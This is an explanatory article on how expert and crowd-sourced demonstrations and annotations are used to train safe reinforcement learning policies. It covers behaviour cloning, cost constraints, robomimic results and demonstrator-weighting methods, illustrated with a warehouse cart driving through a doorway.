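# Expert and crowd data for training safe reinforcement learning policies

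## Demonstrations, annotations and the people who supply them

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions, such as steering a robot or driving a car. The program usually learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, but people can also teach it with demonstrations and annotations. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. An annotation is a person's judgement of recorded behaviour, given as a comparison between two recordings, a score, or a yes-or-no label for whether the behaviour was safe.

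A fixed budget for collecting such data buys either a few hours from skilled people or many hours from unskilled ones. Expert data come from people with proven skill or training in the task, while crowd data come from many people who were not selected for skill. According to *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), agencies that label images often hire non-experts to save money and keep experts for complex jobs that justify the price.

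A hypothetical warehouse wants a motorised cart to drive itself through a doorway without touching the frame, with 5 centimetres to spare on each side. For $2,000, it can hire two trained drivers for ten hours each at $100 an hour and get 20 hours of skilled driving. For the same amount, it can hire two hundred newcomers for half an hour each at $20 an hour and get 100 hours of clumsy driving. It could also pay either group to judge recordings.

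### From human data to a policy

At each step, the cart is in some state (its position, heading and speed) and takes an action (a steering and speed command). A policy, written π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action, the cart receives a reward, which is a number. An episode is one attempt at the doorway, and the horizon is the maximum number of steps in an episode. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Many versions of this objective multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a quicker pass scores slightly better.

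If the cart earns 1 for clearing the doorway and 0 for everything else, its reward is sparse. A cart that begins with random steering may never get through, so all its attempts score 0 and it can't tell which were better. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, such as a small amount for each centimetre of progress. It is easier to learn from but also easier to get wrong. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Human data can also help when rewards are sparse. A demonstration contains a route to the rare reward, and annotations can provide judgements where the task returns only zeros.

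Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, ignores reward altogether. It treats the recordings as a set of worked answers and trains the policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each state. In symbols, it looks for the π that minimises

average over states s in D of KL( π_demo(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) )

where D is the set of recorded states, π_demo is the demonstrator's own policy, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The catch is in D. It holds the states that the demonstrator visited, and once the cart drives itself, its small mistakes carry it into other states, where a low error on D guarantees nothing.

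Offline reinforcement learning also works from fixed recordings, with no new driving. Unlike behaviour cloning, it needs a reward for the recorded steps, and it searches for the policy with the highest return, which may differ from anything the demonstrators did. Bad passes are useful because their low returns are evidence about what to avoid. The difficulty is estimating the value of actions nobody tried. Results depend on coverage (how well the data include what a good policy would visit), and many methods add pessimism by lowering the estimated value of actions the data cover poorly.

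Annotations usually come in through a reward model, a network that learns from them to predict how good a piece of behaviour is. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the network's output as the reward. Murphy, writing about language models, points out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write a good one. The same seems likely for the cart, since a visitor who could never steer it through the doorway can still see it hit the frame. This is a reason to expect crowds to do better as judges than as drivers, at least while the judging is easy. The advantage may disappear for harder judgements, such as whether a cart passed a centimetre too close for its speed.

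### Reward, cost and a limit

The warehouse could handle touches by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose each successful pass earns 1, and a policy always gets through but touches the frame once in every ten passes. With a penalty of 0.5 per touch, it averages 0.95, so eliminating the touches would add only 0.05. With a penalty of 20, it averages −1, which is worse than the 0 a cart would score by staying parked. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary methods that combine both signals into one objective often produce policies that are either too risky or too timid.

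Safe reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. Each step has a reward and also a cost, such as 1 for a touch and 0 otherwise. Write τ for one episode, R(τ) for its total reward and C(τ) for its total cost. The problem is then to choose π so as to

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E means the average over episodes that the policy produces and κ is the limit. Researchers call this setting a constrained Markov decision process. It allows several costs with a limit for each, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lays out, so the cart could have one limit for touching the frame and another for coming too near a person. In the offline version, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates, the algorithm has to find a policy that respects the limit using a static set of recordings.

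The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail on individual runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process that must stay below a maximum temperature but can still overheat on some runs under a policy that meets the constraint. If κ is 0.1 touches per pass, a cart that touches the frame once in every ten passes meets the limit, and so does a cart that drives 99 clean passes and hits the frame ten times on the hundredth.

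When rare, severe events matter, the constraint can use a measure of the tail instead of the average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives conditional value at risk (CVaR) as an option. CVaR at the 1% level is the average cost over the worst 1% of episodes, which is 1 touch for the cart with the scattered touches and 10 for the cart with the rare pile-up.

All of this assumes that the cost is recorded. A sensor on the door frame could count touches, but many violations have no sensor, such as driving in a way that frightens the person on the other side of the door. For those, the cost signal depends on human safety labels, and errors in the labels become errors about what is safe.

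### Three meanings of "safe"

Training safety means few violations while people gather the data and the policy learns. Offline methods look good by this measure because the algorithm never experiments with the real machine. Liu and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where trying unknown actions on real roads is not feasible. But people still have to record the data. Two hundred newcomers will scrape the door frame many times in their hundred hours, and counting violations only after the data exist misses all of those scrapes.

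Deployment safety means few violations once the policy is deployed. Good behaviour during data collection does not guarantee it. Even if the two trained drivers record twenty hours without touching the frame, the cloned policy might drift a few centimetres off their line, reach a position that neither of them was ever in, and hit the frame.

Researchers on safe policy improvement use the word differently again. They want high confidence that the new policy does no worse than the behaviour policy, meaning whoever or whatever produced the data. As *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines it, the requirement is

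Pr( V(π_new) ≥ V(π_old) − ζ ) > 1 − δ

where V is expected return, ζ is the loss one is willing to accept and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If the drivers clear the doorway on 90% of passes, with ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, there must be more than 95% confidence that the new policy clears it on at least 88%.

One algorithm for this is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which keeps to the old policy (the baseline) wherever the data are thin. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the user sets a threshold, and the algorithm may depart from the baseline only for a state and action that appear in the data often enough to meet it. A hundred hours of driving by newcomers would therefore probably let the algorithm change more of the policy than twenty hours of skilled driving would, but the newcomers' driving would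 also be a weaker baseline to improve on.

The guarantee also covers only what V measures. If V counts only cleared doorways, a policy can be a "safe" improvement even if it touches the door frame more often than the people did.

### Who counts as an expert

The term "expert" is also ambiguous. In the warehouse, it could refer to at least four abilities. A driver may steer through the doorway by feel but be poor at telling from a video whether someone else's cart touched the frame. A safety inspector may be excellent at judging the video but unable to drive. An engineer may have neither skill but have domain knowledge, such as which loads tip over and how hard a knock the frame can take. All three may label badly if nobody has taught them the labelling instructions, such as whether brushing the rubber seal counts as a touch.

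Published work often leaves unclear which of these it means. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 machine learning papers that refer to experts or non-experts in their titles. They found no explicit criterion in 51 of the papers, and for 29 of those they could not infer one from the rest of the text. The criteria they could identify were mostly profession (31 papers), education or certification (30) and work experience (20), with some papers counted under more than one. None of these measures how well a person does the task in question.

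One paper in their sample trained a robot arm on people's grasping motions and counted those people as experts because people can pick things up and robots struggle to. By that standard, all two hundred newcomers are experts. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the experts are policies that other safe reinforcement learning algorithms trained under various cost limits. These policies generated more than 75,000 recorded trajectories across 38 simulated tasks. Results on such data can show how an algorithm performs on a mixture of careful and risky behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about human demonstrators, who get tired and have habits.

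Training in the instructions gets the least attention. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers reported annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but their training for only 18.7%, though the researchers stress that unreported training may still have taken place. A language model extracted the data, and it agreed with a reference set about as well as human readers agreed with each other. The human readers agreed less about expertise than about some other categories, so the 86.5% figure is less certain than the 18.7% figure. The expertise figure can also be consistent with Díaz and Smith's count, since a paper can call its annotators experts without giving a criterion.

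Some projects do test the abilities separately. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert-level tasks for evaluating AI systems, recruited researchers and experienced practitioners and required each to pass an examination in their own field. Candidates also had to complete a trial annotation or write a trial task, under the same instructions as the real work. The project excluded people who fell short, even if they had a good CV.

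The label "crowd" is just as loose, and people don't stay unskilled for long. *CrowdMAPS* (2026) recruited 47 people to supply robot actions through a web page; 25 had no experience of robotics and 37 had none with robot arms. Most got faster and more accurate during a round, except on one task. Nearly all were university students, a narrower group than "crowd" suggests. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), "non-expert" participants had half an hour to practise with the robot's controls, which is as long as the warehouse's newcomers work in total, and recording began only when they felt comfortable.

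### How data go wrong

Poor data can be poor in different ways, and the remedy depends on which:

- Random error. A newcomer's hand slips, or a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. The mistakes point in no particular direction.
- Shared bias. Everybody errs the same way, because they had the same teacher, the same camera view or the same misleading instruction.
- Inconsistent strategies. Each person does something sensible, but they do different things.
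- Missing situations. Nobody recorded what to do when the cart arrives at an angle or the floor is wet.

Real crowd data tend to mix different kinds of behavior. In *RoboCrowd* (2024), members of the public operated a robot, and their demonstrations included letting go and grasping again, and grabbing several items at once. Adding such recordings directly to expert data could make the policy worse than one trained on expert data alone, but the recordings were often still useful for initial training before further training on expert data.

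More data cures random error and leaves shared bias untouched, and a line of algebra is enough to see why. Suppose person i tends to drive through the doorway at a distance b + e_i from the centre line, where b is a bias that everyone shares and e_i is that person's own error. The personal errors are independent, average zero and have standard deviation σ. The average line of n people then has an expected squared error of

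b² + σ²/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If the newcomers have σ = 4 centimetres and no shared bias, their average line is typically off by 4/√200, or about 0.3 centimetres. Suppose the two trained drivers have σ = 1 centimetre, but one instructor taught both to keep 3 centimetres to the left, where they can see the wheel. Their average line is off by about 3.1 centimetres, and hiring more of that instructor's pupils would barely improve it. The crowd can share a bias too. If the newcomers steer by a camera that shifts all their lines by 6 centimetres, their average line hits the frame, and adding a thousand more newcomers who use the same camera would not correct it.

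Pooling independent votes improves accuracy only when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 25 annotators independently spots a touch with probability 0.7, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the camera hides the lower part of the frame and the probability falls to 0.4, the majority is right only about 15% of the time, and adding annotators lowers that further. Agreement is therefore a poor test of accuracy. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that pooled labels from non-experts can be highly reliable on general tasks such as judging sentiment, while a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely and amplify a bias they share.

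Some labeling errors are one-sided even though they look random. To imitate noisy data, Liu and colleagues relabel a percentage of high-cost trajectories as "lucky" ones with high reward and low cost, but they don't relabel any safe trajectories as dangerous. If 10% of the dangerous trajectories have a false low cost, that share stays at 10% in a dataset a hundred times larger, and each false label makes dangerous driving look good.

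Averaging also helps only if the learning method averages the demonstrations. A policy that predicts a single action under a squared-error loss will settle near the newcomers' mean line, but one that reproduces the full spread of human behaviour will reproduce their wobble as well. With normally distributed errors, a standard deviation of 4 centimetres and 5 centimetres of clearance, it would touch the frame on about 21% of passes. Averaging does harm when people use different strategies. If a pallet stands in front of the doorway and half the people steer left of it while half steer right, a policy that takes the mean of their actions will drive straight into the pallet.

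Which situations are missing from the demonstrations depends on where people drove. Two drivers who never approach the doorway at an angle leave no record of how to straighten up. Newcomers often approach it at an angle, so their recordings probably contain many more recoveries. Quite a few of those recoveries will be botched, and a policy that simply copies them can't distinguish the bad ones from the good.

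## Imitating skilled and mixed-skill demonstrators

To clone the warehouse's drivers, an engineer first cuts every recording into pairs. Each pair holds the cart's state at one instant and the command the driver gave there. A neural network takes the state as input and outputs a probability for every possible command, and training adjusts the network to reduce

average over recorded pairs (s, a) of −log π(a|s)

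A pair contributes 0.11 to this average if the network gives the driver's command a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is only 0.1. Every pair counts equally, whoever recorded it, so the newcomers' 100 hours would have five times the weight of the trained drivers' 20 hours. After training, the cart runs the network many times a second, and each command helps determine the next state.

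### Why small errors grow

Consider a clone that gives a wrong command on one step in a thousand while it stays among the recorded states. If its first wrong command takes it somewhere no driver went, and every later command is then wrong too, it will average about 5 wrong commands on a pass of 100 steps and about 19 on a pass of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors, and the general theoretical bounds for cloning also grow with the square of the length. A clone that recovered immediately would average only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong commands on the same passes. Real policies fall between these two cases, depending a good deal on whether the demonstrations include recoveries.

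Low imitation error is therefore a poor guide to success. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, trained policies on people's demonstrations of robot-arm tasks, mostly in simulation, and released the data as robomimic. They saved each policy at many points during training. In the Square task, the arm must pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod. The saved version with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in 20.0% of trials, while the best version succeeded in 78.7%. They found the best version by running every one in the simulator. On a real cart, that search would mean many collisions with the door frame.

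### Two good strategies, one bad average

The cart that averages the drivers' steering and hits the pallet fails for a different reason. Averaging minimizes squared error, even when no driver would choose the resulting path. If half the drivers steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right, committing to either side gives an average squared error of 800, while going straight gives 400.

One repair is to let the network output several candidate commands. A Gaussian mixture policy has the form

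π(a|s) = Σ_j α_j N(a; μ_j, σ_j)

where each component j is a bell curve centred on a command μ_j, with spread σ_j and probability α_j. One component can sit at 20 degrees left and another at 20 degrees right, with almost no probability in the middle. When Mandlekar and colleagues ran their policies, they replaced the learned spreads with a value close to zero. The policy then picked one of the strategies without copying the operators' wobble around it.

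A mixture can still switch back and forth between strategies because it samples again at every step. If the state doesn't show which way the cart has begun to turn, the policy may choose left on one step and right on the next. BC-RNN, which is behaviour cloning with a recurrent neural network, carries forward a summary of recent steps, so the policy can continue what it has started. Memory also helps because people act on things that the current state leaves out, such as what they did a second ago. Two newer policies generate sequences of commands. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) outputs a short sequence at once, which gives it fewer chances to switch direction. Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a sequence and can represent many separate strategies.

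The mixture mattered most when several people had supplied the data. On Square, removing it from BC-RNN lowered performance by 2 percentage points with demonstrations from one operator and by 20 points with demonstrations from six. On Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, the losses were 2 and 38 points. These policies received the exact positions of objects. When policies received camera images instead, the pattern held on Square, but the mixture made hardly any difference on Transport.

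### One experienced operator against six of mixed skill

Robomimic allows a fairly direct comparison of expert and mixed-skill demonstrations. For each task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and six operators separately recorded 50 each. The researchers sorted the six by experience into two "better", two "okay" and two "worse" operators. The scores below are success rates on Square for policies that received exact object positions, averaged over three training runs.

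| Demonstrations | Plain cloning | BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 300 from six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 100 "worse" | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 "okay" | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 "better" | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 "worse" and 100 "better" | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 "okay" and 100 "better" | 56.7% | 74.0% |

Plain cloning did 26 points worse with the larger, mixed dataset, and BC-RNN did only 6 points worse. The plain policy had a mixture output too, so the gap between the columns probably comes mostly from memory. (The offline reinforcement learning methods in the study did much worse than BC-RNN on the same human data.)

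The subsets isolate the effect of adding novice demonstrations. Adding 100 "worse" demonstrations to 100 "better" ones improved BC-RNN from 66.0% to 73.3% but reduced plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, so whether novice demonstrations are worth collecting depends on the algorithm that will learn from them.

More expert data would have helped BC-RNN further. With 100 of the experienced operator's demonstrations it reached 67.3%, about the same as with the 100 "better" ones, and with all 200 it reached 84.0%. The second hundred expert demonstrations added about 17 points, compared with about 7 for a hundred novice ones. A newcomer's hour at the warehouse costs a fifth of a trained driver's, so newcomers could provide more improvement for the money, although the less skilled operators also took longer over each demonstration. This estimate is rough because it compares different operators over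 three training runs, and one of the scores has a standard deviation of almost 8 points. The gain from novice data also disappeared when the policy had to work from camera images. Adding the "worse" demonstrations to the "better" ones then took BC-RNN from 60.0% to 57.3%.

How much data a policy needs depends heavily on the task. Policies trained on 40 demonstrations from the experienced operator succeeded 96.7% of the time at lifting a cube and 76.7% at moving a can into a bin, but only 38.7% on Square and 6.7% on Transport. With the mixed data, success rose in a similar way but started lower. On Square, policies trained on 60, 150 and 300 demonstrations from the six operators succeeded 32.0%, 60.7% and 78.0% of the time, and 150 mixed demonstrations gave a lower success rate than 100 expert ones. On the two hard tasks, Square and Transport, success was still rising at the largest dataset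 size for both expert and mixed data.

Small engineering choices could matter more than who gave the demonstrations. When the researchers added the velocity of the robot's hand to the inputs on Square, BC-RNN fell from 84.0% to 42.7% with the experienced operator's data and from 78.0% to 16.0% with the six operators' data. They suspect the network overfits to unnecessary information.

All these figures measure only whether the arm completed the task. An arm that bangs the nut against the rod before finishing scores the same as one that moves cleanly, so the study doesn't show whose demonstrations produced gentler policies.

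### Filtering by outcome and estimating skill

The simplest way to sort demonstrations is to keep the ones that ended in success. For one robomimic dataset, an operator recorded one success and one deliberate failure, throwing the can outside the bin, from each of 100 starting positions. BC-RNN trained on all 200 demonstrations reached a 70.0% success rate, compared with 97.3% when trained on 100 successful demonstrations from the experienced operator. This suggests that the failures caused most of the drop.

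Filtering demonstrations by outcome doesn't separate good successes from poor ones. The six operators' demonstrations on Square all ended with the nut on the rod, yet the "worse" and "better" ones produced very different policies. A demonstration in which a newcomer scrapes the frame but gets through also passes the filter. Discarding failures also loses any information they contain about danger, which methods that learn from unsafe demonstrations try to keep.

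Instead of judging each recording, a method can judge the people. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed ILEED, which needs to know who recorded what but doesn't need anyone's skill level or a separate set of expert data. It gives person i a skill between 0 and 1 in each state,

ρ_i(s) = σ( f(s) · ω_i )

where f(s) is a learned list of the abilities that the state calls for, ω_i is a learned list of how good the person is at each, and σ squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a choice among |A| possible actions, the model of that person's behaviour is

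π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) π(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|

A person with a skill of 1 follows the ideal policy π exactly, and one with a skill of 0 picks actions at random. Training fits π, f and every ω_i together by minimising the average of −log π_i(a|s) over all the recordings. The robot then runs only π.

Suppose there are four possible actions and π gives a probability of 0.01 to the one a demonstrator took. If the person's estimated skill ρ is 0.99, the recording adds 4.4 to the loss and pushes strongly for a change in the policy. If ρ is 0.1, it adds only 1.5 and pushes the policy much less, because many random choices are already expected at that skill level. For continuous commands, ILEED divides the spread of the ideal policy by ρ, so halving the skill doubles the spread.

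On Square, ILEED beat BC-RNN by 7.4 points with the "worse" demonstrations, 6.7 with the "better" ones and 4.0 with both combined. With all six operators, the case most like a crowd, both methods scored 78.0%. In one of the simpler tests, a grid world where hitting an obstacle ends the episode with a large penalty, Beliaev and colleagues simulated one competent demonstrator and nine who acted almost at random. Plain cloning earned an average reward of 0.18, compared with 0.91 for ILEED. This result is relevant to safety because collisions lowered the score, but the researchers generated the bad demonstrators with the same formula that ILEED uses to model them.

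ILEED treats lack of skill as extra randomness, but real people's errors may not fit that assumption. It can't detect a bias that everyone shares, so it would probably treat the newcomers' camera-induced drift as skill, and could even give a lower skill rating to the one driver who stays in the middle.

### A small expert set as the reference

A trusted set of expert demonstrations gives a fixed point to measure the others against. *DemoDICE* supplements a small expert set with a larger set of imperfect demonstrations whose quality nobody has labelled. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use the same two sets in an algorithm called DWBC. It is still behaviour cloning, except that each recorded step gets its own weight. Call the expert set E and the mixed set M. Training then goes as follows:

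1. Train a second network, the discriminator, to output a number d between 0 and 1 for how expert a step looks. Its inputs are the state, the command and the log of the probability that the current policy gives to the command. It minimises

   η · avg_E[−log d] + avg_M[−log(1 − d)] − η · avg_E[−log(1 − d)]

   where avg_E and avg_M are averages over the two sets, and η is a guess at the share of M that is of expert quality.
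2. Limit d to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 and update the policy to minimise

   avg_E[ (α − η/(d(1 − d))) · (−log π(a|s)) ] + avg_M[ 1/(1 − d) · (−log π(a|s)) ]

   where α sets how strongly the policy follows the expert set.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

The last term in the discriminator's loss accounts for the possibility that M contains good driving. Without it, the discriminator would learn to output 1 for everything in E and 0 for everything in M, even a newcomer's perfect pass. In the policy's loss, a step from M has a weight of 10 if it looks expert (d = 0.9) and 1.1 if it looks poor (d = 0.1). Poor steps therefore count about a ninth as much as good ones, but their weight never reaches zero.

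DWBC can work with very little expert data. In one set of tests, Xu, Zhan and colleagues took ten expert trajectories for a simulated robot, hid some of them among 1,000 random ones, and kept the rest as E. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, DWBC scored 87.2 on a one-legged hopping robot with seven trajectories in E and 86.7 with only one. Cloning E alone scored 74.8 and 24.2, respectively. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, however, DWBC scored 3.4 with a single trajectory in E. On a task of opening a door with a robotic hand, DWBC scored 5.2, while cloning 70 expert trajectories alone scored 31.0. DWBC outscored all the alternatives on 27 of 36 datasets.

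The mixed data in the hopping test came from an expert program and a random one, which are much easier to tell apart than a trained driver and a newcomer. The discriminator can also go wrong when E is much smaller than M. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) reports that severe imbalance tends to bias the boundary between expert and other data, and adds a term to the discriminator's objective to counter this. Results also depend on the kind of mixed data. In the experiments of *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023), DemoDICE and DWBC each did well on only one of two kinds: noisy expert data, and all the data from an earlier training run.

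Newer work tries to remove DemoDICE's assumptions. According to *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset*, methods like DemoDICE either require the data to cover everything the expert does or keep the policy close to the dataset, which limits how good the policy can get. The paper's replacement, ReDICE, still aims to match the expert but uses a mixture of expert and suboptimal data. It outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on a real maritime navigation task.

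*SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) assumes that the demonstrators have already been sorted into levels, such as trained drivers, regular staff and newcomers, with only a few recordings at the top. It learns a reward function and a policy together. It gives higher levels more weight when matching the policy to the demonstrators' behaviour, and a penalty of the form α · avg[(r − r̄)²] keeps the learned reward r close to a reference reward r̄ that is higher for steps from more expert levels. Unlike DWBC, it doesn't need expert-quality steps hidden in the mixed data, because poor demonstrations still show how the environment responds, such as where a newcomer's late turn leads. Its weakness is that each level describes a group of people, so a newcomer's excellent recovery gets the same low reference reward as their mistakes.

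### Curating robot demonstrations

Weighting keeps all the data in play, while curation selects a subset before training. Many recent methods score demonstrations by how smooth, quick or varied they are. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, argue that the score should measure what a demonstration does to the finished policy. They train a policy on everything, run it several times, and record a return R of +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. They then estimate how much each recorded step raised or lowered the probability of the actions the robot took. A demonstration's score is, up to a constant,

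average over test runs of R × (its total influence on the actions in that run)

A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and the actions in failed runs less likely. Agia and colleagues report that training on less than a third of the data, chosen by this score, can produce state-of-the-art diffusion policies on robomimic, and that choosing by apparent quality sometimes does worse than choosing at random. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) avoids the test runs by estimating how each demonstration affects performance on held-out demonstrations. It reports success rates up to 23.2% higher in simulation and 30.0% higher on real robots than methods that use only states and actions.

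A larger controlled comparison is less encouraging. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 267 policies on robomimic's mixed-skill demonstrations and compared each selection method with random subsets of the same size and with the full data. No selection significantly outperformed the full data on any of the main tests. With Diffusion Policy on Square, the shortest half of the demonstrations gave 76.5% success, better than a random half (70.7%) but worse than all 300 (79.7%). The best result on Square was 82.4% with three quarters of the data, but the uncertainty range for its difference from the full data runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6.

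Some selections did worse than random ones. One method kept the quarter of the demonstrations that added most to the variety of the set, and success on Square dropped to 41.7%, against roughly 60% to 62% for three random quarters. Of the 75 demonstrations it kept, 51 came from the less skilled operators and 2 from the more skilled, so its measure of variety largely reflected clumsiness. Xu, Chen and colleagues' own implementation of CUPID did no better than a random choice at a quarter of the data (62.8% against 62.5%), although its results with half and three quarters looked better. Three separate runs of the scoring produced rankings that agreed only weakly.

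They also analyzed the score from *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, which rates demonstrations by a quantity computed from the frequencies in the robot's motion. The sum of that quantity over all frequencies equals the demonstration's length squared, multiplied by the average squared distance of the robot's hand from the origin. That distance varies little within a task, so the score ranks demonstrations almost exactly by length. Shuffling the order of the positions would leave the score unchanged, so it can't detect jerky movement.

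Selecting the shortest demonstrations is worrying where safety matters. The driver who gets through the doorway fastest may be the one who cuts closest to the frame, and a filter that keeps the shortest recordings would favour that driver. CUPID has a related weakness. Its score depends only on success, so a demonstration that teaches the cart to scrape through could rank highly. Counting a touch as a failure in the test runs might fix that, provided touches can be detected.

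The way researchers measure success can also create an apparent gain. Xu, Chen and colleagues first reported each policy's best saved version over 50 trials, and found that dropping the longest quarter of the demonstrations raised success on Square from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they instead evaluated each policy's final version over 200 trials with a common set of starting conditions, success was 80.5% with the full data and 79.5% with the selection. BC-RNN's full-data score fell from 76.0% to 67.2% with the same change. Mandlekar and colleagues also reported best versions over 50 trials, so their 7-point gain from adding novices could shrink or grow under a stricter protocol. Plain cloning's 26-point loss with the six operators' data is less likely to be due to the protocol.

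*COBALT* (2026) collected 6,746 demonstrations from people who controlled simulated robots with smartphones, and kept the better half by path length. Policies trained on that half succeeded at high rates on most tasks. This is good evidence that phone users can supply usable demonstrations, but weaker evidence that the filter helps. Showing that would require comparing these policies with ones trained on a random half and on all the demonstrations. *RoboDrop* (2026) uses operator skill as a stand-in for demonstration quality, and also tests its selection method on data in which the researchers deliberately corrupted a tenth of the episodes. Finding corrupted episodes is probably easier than ranking ordinary human demonstrations by quality.

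### Crowd data first, expert data last

Training on expert data last is another way to use crowd data without letting it determine the final behaviour. In *RoboCrowd*, 231 visitors to a university café recorded 817 sessions with a two-armed robot, mostly picking up sweets, and the researchers recorded expert demonstrations of the same tasks. *RoboCrowd* compared three ways of training an ACT policy: on expert data alone, on a mix of both, and on the mix followed by expert data alone. The first four rows below show success rates over 40 trials, and the last two show partial-credit scores out of 100.

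| Task | Expert only | Mixed | Mixed, then expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Chew from a bin, first scene | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Tootsie Roll from a bin | 42.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Hershey's Kiss from a bin | 20.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Hi-Chew from a bin, second scene | 20.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Jelly bean from a dispenser | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Sweet from a sealed bag | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

Simply mixing crowd and expert data did worse than expert data alone on four of the six tasks. Finishing training on expert data did better than expert data alone on four, although with 40 trials a difference of 5 percentage points is weak evidence. On the jelly bean task, where crowd demonstrations were especially varied, finishing on 100 expert demonstrations didn't fix the policy. Crowd data also helped with a new task. A policy trained first on the sealed-bag recordings and then on 50 expert demonstrations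 of opening a bag of tools slid the bag open in 80% of trials, compared with 60% for a policy trained only on the expert demonstrations.

*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same order of training on a larger scale with three vision-language-action models. These are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. The models trained on 5,000 crowdsourced demonstrations in simulation and then on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks. The crowd stage raised success from 8.8% to 57.4% for π0.5, from 6.2% to 25.8% for X-VLA, and from 2.5% to 5.1% for SmolVLA. Both stages used the same simulated robot and library of objects, which probably made the crowd data more useful than they would be elsewhere. Pretraining π0.5 on 19,250 simulated demonstrations before fine-tuning it for a real robot raised its success from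 9.6% to 31.7%.

They then sorted the crowd demonstrations into five grades by how steadily each one made progress, which they could compute because the simulator had recorded the position of every object. In the version that helped all three models, they tagged each written instruction with the demonstration's grade, so the policy could learn from good and bad demonstrations while distinguishing between them. At test time, they asked for grade 5. The tags added about 0.6 percentage points for π0.5, 2.1 for X-VLA and 3.7 for SmolVLA. For π0.5 and X-VLA, adding the crowd data helped far more than grading it. X-VLA did even better when the researchers dropped the lower-quality half of the demonstrations instead, so tagging isn't always the better choice.

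The grades measure progress towards the goal, and a fast, careless demonstration can make steady progress. The grades also matched human judgement only moderately. Three annotators marked the unproductive stretches in 50 demonstrations, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.53 with scores from the version of the grading that helped all three models.

Some of the difference between skilled and unskilled demonstrators comes from the controls, and better equipment can reduce it before any sorting begins. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), people who weren't roboticists practised with unfamiliar robot controllers for 15 minutes and then recorded 20 demonstrations with each. They also did the task with their own hands while software converted the movements into robot data. The success of the resulting policy depended heavily on who had supplied the demonstrations when they used the controllers, but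 not when they used their hands. The comparison covers only nine combinations of person and interface. The warehouse's newcomers may already know how to get a trolley through a doorway and just need more practice with the joystick.

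## Offline reinforcement learning, sparse reward and imperfect data

One newcomer at the warehouse steers the cart neatly to a spot in front of the doorway, then turns too early, jams it against the frame and scores 0. Another wanders across the floor to the same spot, then drives straight through and scores 1. A policy cloned from both runs would copy some of each person's mistakes, and keeping only the successful runs would discard the neat approach. Offline reinforcement learning can join the good approach to the good finish, which researchers call stitching, and produce a pass that neither person drove.

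### How value reaches the early steps

Most offline methods learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from giving command a in state s and acting well afterwards. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose one command takes the cart from the spot in front of the doorway to the other side. That command receives a reward of 1, so its value approaches 1. The command that brought the first newcomer to the spot received no reward, but the best command from there has a value of 1, so the earlier command's target is 0.99 when γ is 0.99. Further rounds of training propagate this value back to the start, one step at a time.

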